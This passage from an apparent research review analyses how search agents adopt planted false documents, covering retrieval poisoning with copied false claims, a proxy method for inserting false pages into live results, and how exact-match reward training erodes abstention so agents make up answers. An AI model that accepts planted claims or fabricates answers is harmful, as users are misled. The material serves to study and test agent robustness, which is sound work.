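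Trustworthiness had a much smaller effect, and some systems ignored it. *Search-R1* answered 80.2% of questions correctly when the documents looked trustworthy and 79.0% when none did. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort fell from 63.2% to 33.0%, mostly because it kept searching until its budget ran out. But the gossip-style documents were accurate, so a system that ignored their appearance got the right answer, while a cautious one scored lower. Testing whether models make good use of signs of reliability would require pairing false documents that look untrustworthy with true ones that look trustworthy.

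Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that gives credit for caution. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong or unreadable one earns 0. An abstention or an exhausted budget earns 1 − ρ, where

ρ = (share trustworthy) × (share relevant) × (share factual)

If every document is false, ρ is 0 and an abstention earns full marks. This makes sense when the truth cannot be found, but the formula also gives full marks to a system that uses up its budget on accurate pages from gossip sites. Averaged over the three conditions at 0%, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96, although only 27% of its answers were correct. The share of each outcome is therefore more informative than the combined score.

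The results depended heavily on the question set. When every document was false, the systems answered 33.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 60% on HotpotQA with only false documents and 66% without search, so most of its apparent robustness came from knowledge the model already had from training. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that HotpotQA needs a no-search baseline when used to test search agents.

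Human annotators checked 50 documents and rejected 13 of 69 labels that marked a document as factual, which suggests that the good condition contained some errors. Many of the deliberate errors, such as the claim that Debussy was a Baroque composer, were much cruder than the planted claims in the other two studies.

### Distractors that only add work

Irrelevant documents did so much harm at 0% relevance because they replaced the useful ones. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding irrelevant records without removing useful ones. Their agents work in simulated business systems on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent should look up the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that the customer is eligible.

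The test used 43 cases that each called for one action. The researchers gave the agents a package of relevant tool responses, with or without irrelevant records mixed in. The table gives the average change caused by the irrelevant records when all the necessary evidence was available.

| Model | Extra information calls | Change in how often the agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.65 | −2.3 points |
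| GLM-5.2 | 0.67 | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.33 | 0.0 points |

The 95% interval for Qwen's extra calls includes zero. With so few cases, a change of 2.3 or 2.4 points is a net difference of one case. The distractors made at least two of the agents look up more information but had little visible effect on their decisions. A test this small could miss a modest effect.

Missing evidence was a bigger problem than distractors. When the researchers withheld a decisive record without adding distractors, the agents still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases. When the researchers also added distractors, every model made about one more information call per case. The agents also acted in two to four more cases, but the intervals for these increases in action all include zero. More searching therefore doesn't show that an agent has become more careful. The tester has to check whether the extra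 calls found anything the decision depended on.

### Not finding the truth or not using it

An agent can give the planted answer because it never found evidence against it, or because it found that evidence and didn't use it. *DRNoise* separates the two with a simple identity. Let r be the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. Let δ₀ be the probability of the false answer without a refutation, and δ₁ the probability with one. Then

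P(false answer) = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

A low r means that the agent doesn't find the truth, and a high δ₁ means that it doesn't use it.

Stopping early can produce a large failure rate even in an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose that refuting the false page takes m more searches, each of which succeeds, and that the agent stops with probability s before each one. If it accepts the false answer whenever it stops early, the probability of a false answer is

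1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent needs four searches and has a 25% chance of stopping before each one, it has about a 68% chance of stopping too early. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent ends the search itself rather than running out of searches.

GPT-5.4's runs fit this explanation in part. In the *DRNoise* tasks, it made an average of 7.1 searches without the false document and 4.5 with it. All 100 runs with the false document retrieved at least one true record that supported the answer, but only 16 retrieved a complete set, compared with 45 without it. Retrieving one true record is thus only weak evidence that the model had enough information to answer. For example, a vendor directory alone doesn't show which supplier delivered on time.

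But finding a complete set gave little protection against the false document. GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer in at least 10 of the 16 runs where it retrieved one (63%) and in at least 58 of the other 84 (69%). These are minimums because the published breakdown covers only tasks that the model had solved without the false document. The model also didn't always need a complete set. Without the false document, it solved 81 tasks but retrieved a complete set in only 45, so it solved at least 36 from partial records.

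GPT-5.4 did far better when it didn't have to search. Given all the original records at once, it solved all 100 tasks. When the false document was included, it still solved 91 and gave the planted answer on 8. The model can therefore resolve the conflict when it has all the records together. During a search, the records arrive over several steps, mixed with other documents, and the model has to decide whether to keep checking.

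A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Two instructions that specifically told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67% and 64%. These two instructions describe the trap, so they aren't a fair test of a defense. However, the gains show that the model often can check the evidence but doesn't.

The *Synthetic Web* runs contain both kinds of failure. GPT-4o stopped after one article on the penalty question, although the next results contained the correct figure. In some attempts, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong answer of $8.7 million. Shah and Ozgur describe individual runs but don't count how often each failure occurred, so their results don't show which is more common.

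The studies suggest that the agents failed mainly because they didn't check their answers. They could reach the truth, and GPT-5.4 could recognize it when given all the records, but a direct answer often led them to stop gathering evidence or to skip comparing what they had gathered. To separate these causes, a tester can run the same questions with the full evidence supplied, as *DRNoise* did, and record which documents the model retrieves in its own searches.

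### What a synthetic collection leaves out

On the real web, a model may recognize a government site or a well-known newspaper and give it more weight than an unknown blog. This is one of the most useful defenses against a false page, but the model could not use it in the invented worlds. Every site was new to it, and it read only a few articles per question, so it had little chance to learn which sites were reliable.

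A model's own knowledge is another defense against false pages, but Shah and Ozgur removed it by dropping the questions that GPT-5 could answer without tools. Their test therefore can't measure an override rate, which is how often false evidence replaces a correct answer the model already knew. The results apply best to questions on new or obscure subjects, where a model knows little that could contradict a false page.

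Synthetic text can also be too uniform. Shah and Ozgur note that their articles may vary less in style than real pages, and their worlds contain no images. Rousseau and colleagues returned one short document per search, so their agents never had to choose between conflicting results in the same list. The study's false documents also weren't written to agree with each other, which made the truth easier to spot over several searches. A false claim that many websites have copied would be harder to detect.

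These environments don't measure how often users would encounter such a page. Shah and Ozgur put the false article in every adversarial run, and GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document in all 100 of its main *DRNoise* runs. If only 2% of real searches returned a page as damaging as the one that lowered GPT-5's score by 46.9 points, the average drop would be about 0.9 points. The drop would be much larger on a topic where someone had pushed a false page to the top of the results.

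## Whether fixed-trajectory results hold in live search

In a fixed-trajectory test, every model that replays the perfume run reads the New Orleans page after the same query and earlier results. A model that runs its own searches may never see that page, or may see it alongside three accurate ones. The test therefore predicts live behavior only if live search would produce similar conditions or the differences don't affect the answer.

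### What a recorded run holds constant

Five things can vary in live search: the queries, the order of the results, whether the model sees the false page, whether it also sees a page with the true answer, and when it stops. The frozen version of a replay fixes all five, while the resumed version fixes them only up to the altered return.

In live search these five things affect each other, because a false page can end the search early or change the next query. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) planted pages with a false answer to the question "Who wrote the song sung by the performer of The Story?" The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the planted pages named his bandmate Tim Hanseroth. The *Search-R1* model then searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave his name. Everything it read after the planted pages may have been accurate, but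 it had searched only for support for the wrong man.

Even a harmless change to a query's wording can alter the search results a model reads. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) took queries from agents' runs and changed each by replacing one word with a synonym, adding a word or deleting one. They ran both versions on the Wikipedia search engine from *Search-R1*, converted each set of results to a vector and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way. Many of the changes lowered the similarity to below 0.6. The results recorded in a trajectory are therefore only one of many widely varying sets that the same model could have received for the same question. The measure compares the results as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the page with the answer disappeared.

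Live results therefore vary a lot between runs. Fu and colleagues ran each agent twice on 3,197 questions, and GPT-4o answered 8.3% of them correctly in only one of the two runs. For the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had only brief training in the search loop's format, the share answered correctly in only one run was similar to or larger than the share answered correctly in both. Random word choice causes some of this variation even when the search results are the same. Whatever the cause, a single live run is a poor estimate of how a model behaves on a question.

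In another test, Fu and colleagues changed one word of the first query and counted the answers that went from right to wrong. The share of such answers was 8.6 points lower for their own 7-billion-parameter model than for the *Search-R1* model of the same size. But they don't subtract the answers that would have turned wrong in a second run with the original query. Their model may therefore be more consistent from run to run, rather than better at recovering from a poor query.

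### Weighting adoption by evidence reach

The chance of finding the true page can be written into the adoption rate. Let r be evidence reach, a₁ the adoption rate in runs that retrieve the passage with the true answer, and a₀ the rate in the other runs. Then

live adoption rate = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀

This has the same form as the *DRNoise* identity, with the true passage in place of a refutation. A fixed test can estimate a₁ or a₀, depending on whether the tester includes the true passage, but it can't estimate r.

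Yang, Zeng and Li measured all three quantities in a controlled environment. They divided the 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages and used a search engine that returned three passages per query, with a limit of four searches. Their 1,114 questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, and they knew which passage stated the answer to each question. A language model wrote short passages that stated a wrong answer without any supporting facts. The researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of this claim to the Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the correct answer in place.

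One question asks when the person William Flannery was an architect for entered the publishing business. Flannery's page names William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's page gives the year as 1887. When eight planted copies gave the year as 1890, the *Search-R1* model searched once for "William Flannery architect for", received three of the copies, and answered 1890 without ever searching for Hearst.

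The researchers scored only the questions that each model had answered correctly without the copies, and counted how many switched to the planted answer. Across *Search-R1* and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, 29% to 48% of the correct answers switched with one copy, and 58% to 66% with eight. With eight copies, the largest model was no less likely to switch than the smallest, at 63% of its questions compared with 61%.

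The table splits the results for Qwen2.5-7B by whether the model retrieved the true passage. The last column applies the formula to the first three.

| Copies of the false claim | Reach | Adoption, true passage retrieved | Adoption, not retrieved | Overall adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% | 57.7% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |

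With eight copies, the calculation is

0.201 × 30.8 + 0.799 × 69.7 ≈ 61.9

The main comparison in *EchoSpec* gives 58.8% for the same condition, presumably from a separate run.

A fixed test that always showed the true passage next to the copies would suggest an adoption rate of about 31%, half the rate when the model searched for itself. A fixed test that replaced the true passage with a false one would suggest about 70%, which is much closer to the live rate in this case. Each figure is correct for only one group of runs.

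The size of the error follows from the formula. A test that always shows the true passage understates adoption by

(1 − r) × (a₀ − a₁)

This is 6 points with one copy and 31 points with eight. Such a test may therefore measure the effect of one bad page fairly well, but not that of a claim that many sites have copied. If the true passage made no difference to adoption, a₀ − a₁ would be zero and the test would be accurate at any level of reach.

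### How the copies work

Yang, Zeng and Li conclude that the copies do harm by keeping the model from reaching the true passage, but their numbers only partly support this. Overall adoption of the claim rose by 16.5 points between one copy and eight, while the share of runs that reached the true passage fell. That fall accounts for 4.2 points of the rise if the adoption rates for runs that did and didn't reach the passage are held at their one-copy values, and 12.6 points if they are held at their eight-copy values. Under either calculation, something else contributed. Runs that missed the true passage adopted the claim more often when more copies repeated it (69.7% against 52.2%).

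When each search returns three results, a model can easily see nothing but copies. Eight copies can fill the first two result lists even if the search engine never repeats a passage. Yang, Zeng and Li tested such an engine, and Qwen2.5-7B's adoption rate hardly changed (60.1%, against 58.8% with the ordinary engine). The models usually stopped after one or two searches, before the engine ran out of copies.

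The models also stopped searching early when the planted claims were true. When the researchers planted eight copies of the correct answer, in the same wording as the false ones, accuracy rose from 17–26% to 48–57%. With either true or false copies, *Search-R1* cut its searches from about 2.5 per question to 1.9. It seems to stop when a passage states an answer, true or not. Raising the limit from four searches to eight made almost no difference, because the model still used only about two.

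Changing the search engine had little effect on adoption. At eight copies, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the claim on 61.7% of questions with a different vector-based engine and on 60.6% with keyword search. But all three engines ranked passages by their text alone, and a commercial search engine may also use links, popularity and the age of a page.

### Rankings can change too

A developer choosing between models may care less about the exact adoption rate than about which model has the lowest, but that ranking isn't reliable either. Yang, Zeng and Li also report the split for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained with reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other also lost points for wrong ones. The table gives the results with eight copies.

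| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Reach | Adoption, true passage retrieved | Adoption, not retrieved | Overall adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 66.9% |
| Reward plus penalty | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% | 71.2% |

The version trained with a penalty came last when the models searched for themselves, but a test that always showed the true passage would rank it first, with the lowest adoption rate.

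The samples are too small to be sure of this reversal. The original model answered about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the clean collection, and with eight copies it retrieved the true passage on about 40 of those. The difference between 30.8% and 24.5% could easily be chance. The three versions also answered different questions correctly, so each row covers a different set of questions. But the overall order was the same in the paper's main comparison, and the example shows that a ranking based on one group of runs can differ from the ranking over all of them.

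### The runs that find the truth are not a random sample

Qwen2.5-7B's rate might not be 30.8% if every run found the true passage, because the runs that did find it may differ from the rest in other ways. They probably include the runs on easier questions, where an obvious query leads to the right page. They may also include runs in which the model already gave the copies little weight and kept searching for that reason. Both kinds of run would adopt the false claim less often even if they had never found the true passage.

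Yang, Zeng and Li ran a test that offers a partial check, in which they forced the model to keep searching. They told Qwen2.5-7B to verify its answer, and in one version the program also rejected any answer given before the third search. With eight copies, the compulsory searches raised reach from 10.6% to 27.5% and lowered adoption from 64.8% to 54.1%. If seeing the true passage caused the whole gap in adoption between 69.7% and 30.8%, the 16.9-point rise in reach should lower adoption by about 6.6 points. Adoption fell by 10.7 points, so this test gives no sign that the passage matters less than the formula assumes.

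This check is loose, though, because the reach figures cover all the questions, while the adoption figures cover only those the model could answer on the clean collection, and reach may have risen more on those questions. The extra searches may also have helped without reaching the true passage. Even with three compulsory searches, the model answered only 7.8% of all questions correctly. Yang, Zeng and Li report that models forced to continue often searched for the planted answer and sometimes adopted it even after retrieving the true passage.

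The value of r is also specific to this collection and these questions. Each question had one known passage with the answer, and the models saw no website names that might have helped them judge a source. On the live web, Britney Spears's birthplace appears on many accurate pages. If reach for that question were 95%, the same two adoption rates would give an overall rate of about 33%. For an obscure fact with one accurate page, reach could be lower than 20%, especially if someone had worked to push the false pages up the search rankings.

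The formula also assumes that the false claim is available for the model to find. As with the other tests that use planted pages, forecasting the effect on users would require knowing how often live searches return such a claim.

### Separating the material from the search

When a model does worse in its own searches than in a fixed test, it may have retrieved worse material, or it may have handled the same material worse because it arrived in pieces over several steps. A tester can separate the two with three conditions:

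- In the curated condition, the tester chooses the pages and gives them to the model all at once.
- In the replayed condition, the model receives, again all at once, the pages that it retrieved in its own earlier search.
- In the active condition, the model searches for itself.

The total difference then splits into two parts:

active − curated = (replayed − curated) + (active − replayed)

The first part is the effect of what the model found, because only the pages differ. The pages are the same in the second part, so it is the effect of the search process.

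*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this design on a different task, in which models proposed research hypotheses in 40 scientific subfields. In the curated condition, a model read the titles and abstracts of a fixed set of papers. In the active condition, it had only the subfield's name and a scientific literature search tool it could call up to ten times. Three language models scored each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on qualities such as originality and feasibility.

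Replayed papers raised the average score by 0.08 over curated ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.21). Active search added another 0.26 (p < 0.001), so about three quarters of the total gain came from the search process rather than the papers. Without papers or tools, models scored about as well as they did with the curated papers, so reading a supplied list seems to have helped them very little.

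The process part combines the effects of choosing what to read next, working over several turns and operating the tool correctly during active search, and Mo and colleagues don't separate these. They also limited the replayed papers to the number in the curated set, so if a model had found more, losing the extra ones would count as an effect of the process. Language models gave all the scores. The test contained no planted falsehoods, so the split of 0.08 and 0.26 can't be applied to misleading evidence.

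The results for individual models are more directly relevant to a tester because they show how much a fixed test can miss. The strongest quarter of models scored 0.76 higher in active search than with curated papers, while the weakest quarter scored 0.18 lower. Llama-4 Maverick scored slightly higher than Qwen3.5-9B with curated papers (4.34 against 4.23) but much lower in active search (3.84 against 4.87). Among the better half of the models, scores reliably separated only 12% of pairs with curated papers, compared with 62% in active search.

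The *DRNoise* tests already include two of the three conditions for misleading evidence. GPT-5.4 solved most tasks when it received all the records at once, but failed most when it had to search. In the missing condition, it would receive only the records its own searches had retrieved. If it still failed most tasks, most of the gap would come from records it hadn't found. If it solved most of them, it must have had enough evidence during the search and failed to use it.

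The replayed pages should keep the tool-call format, as in a fixed-trajectory test, because changing the format would add a third difference between the conditions.

### What simulation-to-live results cover

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *SearchGym* that skills learned in an artificial search environment carry over to the live web. They trained models on about 3,600 invented documents, then tested them with a commercial search service. They compared their 7-billion-parameter model with ASearcher, which was built on the same base model but trained on the live web. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts, on two sets of difficult research questions.

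| Training environment | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents (*SearchGym*) | 42.7% | 49% |
| Live web (ASearcher) | 38.8% | 32% |
| Local collection (ASearcher) | 26.2% | 43% |

The GAIA test had 103 questions, so the first two models differ by four questions. The lead on xbench-DeepSearch is much larger. But the two versions of ASearcher ranked in opposite orders on the two tests, and the *SearchGym* model also had different training questions and was trained in stages from easy to hard. The result is decent evidence that a model can learn to search in an invented world and use the skill on the live web, but it doesn't show that invented documents are better training material than real ones.

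It also provides no direct evidence about how models handle false pages. Zhang, He and colleagues wanted clean rewards, so they built every document from one consistent set of facts. They kept a link between two documents only if at least 5 of 15 trial queries found the second one. A model trained on these documents could always find the truth and never had to reject a planted claim. Higher accuracy on the live web could therefore come from better queries alone, with no change in how the model handles false pages.

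*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "sim-to-real" in a much narrower sense, for faults such as typing errors, duplicate tool names and server failures. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues linked each of 22 kinds of fault to a problem that software users had reported or earlier research had documented, and inserted the faults into 199 single-turn benchmark tasks. This makes the faults realistic, but it doesn't show how often they occur in normal use. In the tests of temporary errors such as timeouts, every run contained an error. A timeout is also easier to recognize than a fluent page that gives the wrong birthplace.

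### False claims on the open web

Evidence also comes from public systems. In February 2026, chatbots repeated a fabricated article within a day. In October 2026, four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week. An August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, was more reassuring, with chatbots debunking about three quarters of the false narratives put to them.

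The first two cases prove that a new falsehood can get from a web page into an answer quickly. Laboratory tests that guarantee the model sees the falsehood can't show this, because in these cases the live search engine had to find the page and rank it high enough for the model to read it. But one successful attempt doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Failed attempts are also less likely to become news.

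The cases also differ in reach. An invented concept has no accurate page, so a search can return only the false account or nothing. Reach is therefore close to zero, and the result is comparable at most to a₀, the adoption rate without the true passage. Fact-checkers have probably addressed a false narrative that is widespread enough for testers to notice, so a chatbot that searches for it has a good chance of finding a correction. The NPR and NewsGuard result could therefore be much better than the other two even if all the systems treated what they read the same way.

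A debunking rate of three quarters also does not imply an adoption rate of one quarter, because the remaining answers could include refusals and vague replies as well as repeated falsehoods. A chatbot could also debunk a familiar narrative using what it learned in training, without reading any page about it. Laboratory studies exclude or measure these cases by running the same question without the false page and recording what the model retrieved. Outside testers of a commercial chatbot can see its citations but usually not every result it received, and the company may change the model or the search engine between questions.

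The 62% from *EchoSpec* is therefore not comparable to the 25% of narratives that chatbots didn't debunk. The first figure comes from questions that a small model could answer by searching, with eight false copies in the collection. The second comes from commercial products tested on well-known falsehoods, with an unknown amount of exposure.

### A direct comparison

The most useful test would apply the same alteration to the same models on fixed trajectories and in live search. It would need at least eight models from several developers, which gives 28 pairs for checking whether the rankings agree. Some should have open weights so the tester can replay their full reasoning. Each model would answer the same few hundred questions in every condition, and the tester would confirm on the day of the test that a live search can still find the true answer.

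Publishing false pages on the open web would mislead people and other systems. A safer method is to place a program between the model and a real search engine, and have it insert the false page into the results before the model reads them. Yang, Song and colleagues similarly rewrote the results of a live search service, but they removed the correct answer every time, which in effect set reach to zero. Here the program should leave the accurate results in place and insert the false page at a rank the tester fixes in advance, for any query on which the page would plausibly appear.

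Each model would then answer every question under five conditions:

1. A frozen run with the false page and without the true passage, to estimate a₀.
2. A frozen run with both, to estimate a₁.
3. A resumed run that continues from the false page with ordinary live search.
4. Live search without the false page.
5. Live search with the false page inserted.

The last two should run on the same day, because the web changes, and at least three times each, because single runs vary so much. In a random half of the runs in the fifth condition, the program could also insert the true passage. This would solve the selection problem, because chance rather than the model's searching would decide which runs get the passage.

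The log should record every query, the full ranked list of results, the snippets, the pages the model opened and the number of searches before it stopped. The tester can calculate exposure and reach from this log. Reach is harder to score on the live web than in a closed collection, because many different pages may contain the answer. A language model can mark the pages that do, and a person should check a sample of its decisions.

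To compare the sizes, the tester puts the two frozen rates and the logged reach into the formula and sets the prediction against the observed live rate. With 300 questions, if the fixed and live tests disagree on 30% of them, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about

√(0.30 / 300) ≈ 3.2 points

so the 95% interval is about 6 points on either side. That is enough to detect an error like the 31 points in the eight-copy example, but not one of 3 or 4 points. The tester should decide before the test how large a disagreement would matter.

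To compare the rankings, the tester counts how many of the 28 pairs come out in the same order in both settings, leaving out pairs too close to separate in either one. If the order agrees but the sizes don't, a fixed test is good enough for choosing a model but not for estimating how often users will see false answers. If the sizes agree only after weighting by reach, developers could keep using cheap fixed tests and take the weights from a log of ordinary searches. If the fixed-test rates don't match the live ones even among runs that read the same pages, the search process changes how models treat evidence, and only tests of whole searches will measure that effect.

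## Comparing models before and after training on tool use

Search-R1 and the other agents in the *EchoSpec* tests learned to search through extra training. When such an agent accepts a planted claim, the training may have made it more likely to do so, or the original model may already have had this weakness. Testers can check by giving the same bad evidence to the model before and after training. A change in how often the model accepts the claim still has several possible causes, because training also changes which questions the model can answer and how it searches.

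### Why training could push either way

Training a model to imitate examples of tool use may teach it to trust what its tools return. If the examples are filtered for correct answers, the tool usually returned something useful, so the model sees thousands of cases where the answer comes from the retrieved passage and few where the passage is doubted.

Outcome-reward training on a clean collection has a similar bias. If nobody has planted misleading passages, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, so a model that answers immediately usually gets the full reward. Checking a second page adds no reward and uses up one of the model's few searches.

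There are also reasons to expect the opposite. On multi-hop questions, training rewards runs that search again, because a model that stops at the page about the perfume Curious won't find where Britney Spears was born. Training could therefore teach a model to identify when a page is about the wrong person and write a better query, which would also help it get past some false pages.

An outcome reward may teach a model to rely less on what it reads, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from a page or from knowledge stored in the model's weights. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) blame this for what they call evidence fabrication, where an agent's reasoning isn't grounded in the text it retrieved. They had a language model judge runs by agents trained with reinforcement learning, and found fabrication rates of 16.0% for Search-R1, 13.4% for IKEA and 11.1%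 for AutoRefine. Such an agent would ignore some false pages as well as true ones.

These rates don't show that training created the habit, because all three agents had already been trained. The judge was also instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct, so the rates may include correct answers that came from the agent's own knowledge.

### Search-R1 and the model it came from

Yang, Zeng and Li compared Search-R1 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it was trained from, using the Wikipedia collection with planted copies of a false claim. Among the questions Search-R1 had answered correctly without the copies, it adopted the false claim on 48% when there was one copy and on 66% when there were eight. Both rates are four to five percentage points higher than Qwen2.5's.

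The size of the gap is uncertain. In the paper's separate main comparison, the gap is 4 points with one copy and 10 with eight (69.1% against 58.8%). Search-R1 also used its own prompt, while the untrained model's prompt allowed it to abstain. A further test gave both models the prompt that allows abstention and a search engine that never repeats a passage. In that test, Search-R1 adopted the claim more often by 1.8 points with one copy, 2.0 with three and 5.9 with eight.

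These gaps are small given the sample sizes, about 200 questions for the untrained model and 290 for Search-R1. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval for a difference between the two adoption rates would be about ±9 points.

The retraining experiments are better evidence because they hold the starting model and the training questions constant. Yang, Zeng and Li applied the Search-R1 recipe, with its exact-match reward, to the same 7-billion-parameter model. With eight copies, the retrained model adopted the false claim on 63% to 69% of questions across two training runs. The researchers then repeated the training on a smaller Qwen model and on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each measure before and after training, with one training run per model. In the table, reach covers all runs, and the last column covers questions for which the researchers had deleted the passage with the true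 answer.

| Starting model | Adoption, one copy | Adoption, eight copies | Reach, eight copies | Abstention, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% → 42.7% | 62.5% → 71.5% | 5.1% → 11.6% | 36.3% → 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 35.2% | 58.8% → 67.7% | 7.1% → 15.9% | 49.2% → 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% → 33.8% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 10.8% → 17.6% | 5.0% → 2.8% |

Yang, Zeng and Li conclude that reinforcement learning makes models defer more to false claims. Their table supports this for the two Qwen models when they see eight copies of the false claim. With a single copy, training lowered adoption of the claim in one of the Qwen models. In Llama, it lowered adoption with both one copy and eight.

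Results were similar for seven released agents, including Search-R1. With eight copies, six of the agents adopted the claim more often than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, at rates from 59.8% to 72.9%. The seventh, AWA-RL, whose training includes a reward for abstaining, matched the untrained model at 58.6%. With one copy, two of the seven adopted the claim less often than the untrained model. The comparison is rough because the agents used their own prompts and didn't all start from the same version of Qwen.

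### More searching and more believing

Training had opposing effects on Qwen2.5-7B. The next table extends the earlier eight-copy comparison of the untrained and exact-match versions to one and three copies. The last column applies the reach formula to the other three, so its values differ slightly from the rates above.

| Copies | Reach | Adoption, true passage retrieved | Adoption, not retrieved | Overall adoption |
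|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% → 72.0% | 39.2% → 27.0% | 52.2% → 56.8% | 45.4% → 35.3% |
| 3 | 26.3% → 42.7% | 31.4% → 42.5% | 67.1% → 72.2% | 57.7% → 59.5% |
| 8 | 20.1% → 31.2% | 30.8% → 33.7% | 69.7% → 81.9% | 61.9% → 66.9% |

The trained model found the true passage more often than the untrained one at every level. It also searched more. In a test with a different vector-based search engine, training raised the number of searches per question on the clean collection from 1.2 to 2.5. But when the trained model failed to find the true passage, it was more likely to accept the planted claim than it had been before training.

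Whether the training helped or harmed overall depends on how easy the truth is to find. With eight copies, the higher reach alone would have lowered adoption from 61.9% to

0.312 × 30.8 + 0.688 × 69.7 ≈ 57.6

With eight copies of the planted page, the trained model's greater readiness to accept the claim raised adoption by 9.3 points, to 66.9%. With one copy, the trained model reached the true passage in almost three quarters of its runs, and this gain from searching outweighed its greater readiness to accept the claim. Training therefore made this model appear more robust in tests with one planted page and less robust in tests with eight.

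### Why an exact-match reward discourages abstention

The clearest effect of the training was that the model abstained less often. Yang, Zeng and Li removed the passage that answers each question, searched the collection for related passages that still gave the answer, and removed those too. They dropped the question if any such passages remained. The correct response was then to abstain, which the prompt allowed. Before training with the Search-R1 recipe, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Afterward, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the training run, and most of the drop came within the first 100 training steps.

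One question was which childhood nickname the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. Without the passage, the model trained on exact match made up a plausible nickname.

A short calculation shows why the reward favors this. Suppose a model has a candidate answer that is correct with probability p. Since exact-match scoring treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the expected rewards are

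answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Answering is better whenever p is above zero. A guess with one chance in a thousand of being right still beats an abstention, because a wrong answer costs nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs λ, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), and answering beats abstaining only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 0.1 sets it at about 9%. Exact match has no penalty (λ = 0), so its threshold is 0.

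GRPO trains this preference into the model. If one guess in a group of attempts is correct, training makes the abstentions in that group less probable. If every guess is wrong, the guesses and abstentions all score 0 and nothing changes. Training can therefore only make abstaining less likely. Unanswerable questions could correct this if the model were rewarded for abstaining on them, but the usual training sets contain only questions with answers.

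The calculation shows what the reward favors, but the reward can only discourage abstention if a model tries abstaining during training. This may explain why the released Search-R1 still abstained often when a prompt allowed it to. With its own prompt, which doesn't offer abstention as an option, it abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence. With a prompt from Yang, Zeng and Li that did, it abstained on 36.6%. The models they trained with that second prompt could abstain during training, lost reward when they did, and almost stopped. Testing Search-R1 with only its own prompt would have wrongly suggested that it had lost the ability to abstain.

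The size of the loss also depends on how well the untrained models chose when to abstain. Every model in the test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B must therefore have abstained on roughly 40% of the questions it could have answered by searching, so it mostly abstained regardless of whether the evidence was available. Training removed this poorly targeted caution, but that still hurts users who ask unanswerable questions, because an invented answer is worse than no answer.

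Adoption might also have risen partly because the models abstained less, since a model that declines to answer can't give the planted answer. This is consistent with the results for the three models. Both Qwen models abstained often before training and adopted more false claims afterwards with eight copies, while Llama rarely abstained before training and adopted fewer afterwards. But keeping the ability to abstain wasn't enough to prevent adoption. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with a penalty for wrong answers still abstained on 32.5% of the questions with deleted evidence, but it adopted the false claim on 69.4% with eight copies.

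### Four training recipes on three models

In the *EchoSpec* experiments, the exact-match training used only clean pages. Yang, Song and colleagues tested whether common training methods reduce adoption when the training data include false returns. They trained three open models, Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, on search questions that don't appear in their test. Each model went through four recipes separately:

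- Plain imitation used 194 successful trajectories with correct search results.
- Imitation with recovery examples added 64 trajectories in which the model received false results but answered correctly.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of responses to the same false result. In each pair one response resisted the false answer and the other adopted it, and the training made the first more probable relative to the second.
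- GRPO used 452 questions, each with a correct and a false set of results, and rewarded a correct answer in both cases.

They then ran each trained model twice on the 418 FreshQA questions, once with correct results and once with confusable false answers. The table gives accuracy with correct results and the adoption rate with false answers. The rates for plain imitation are the untrained rates plus the published changes. The last column is the number of runs that adopted the false answer, calculated from the published rates, divided by all 418 questions.

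| Model | Training | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption | False answers over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | None | 92.8% | 83.1% | 73.0% |
| | Plain imitation | 91.6% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| | Imitation with recovery | 90.7% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| | DPO | 91.1% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| | GRPO | 92.1% | 80.6% | 70.6% |
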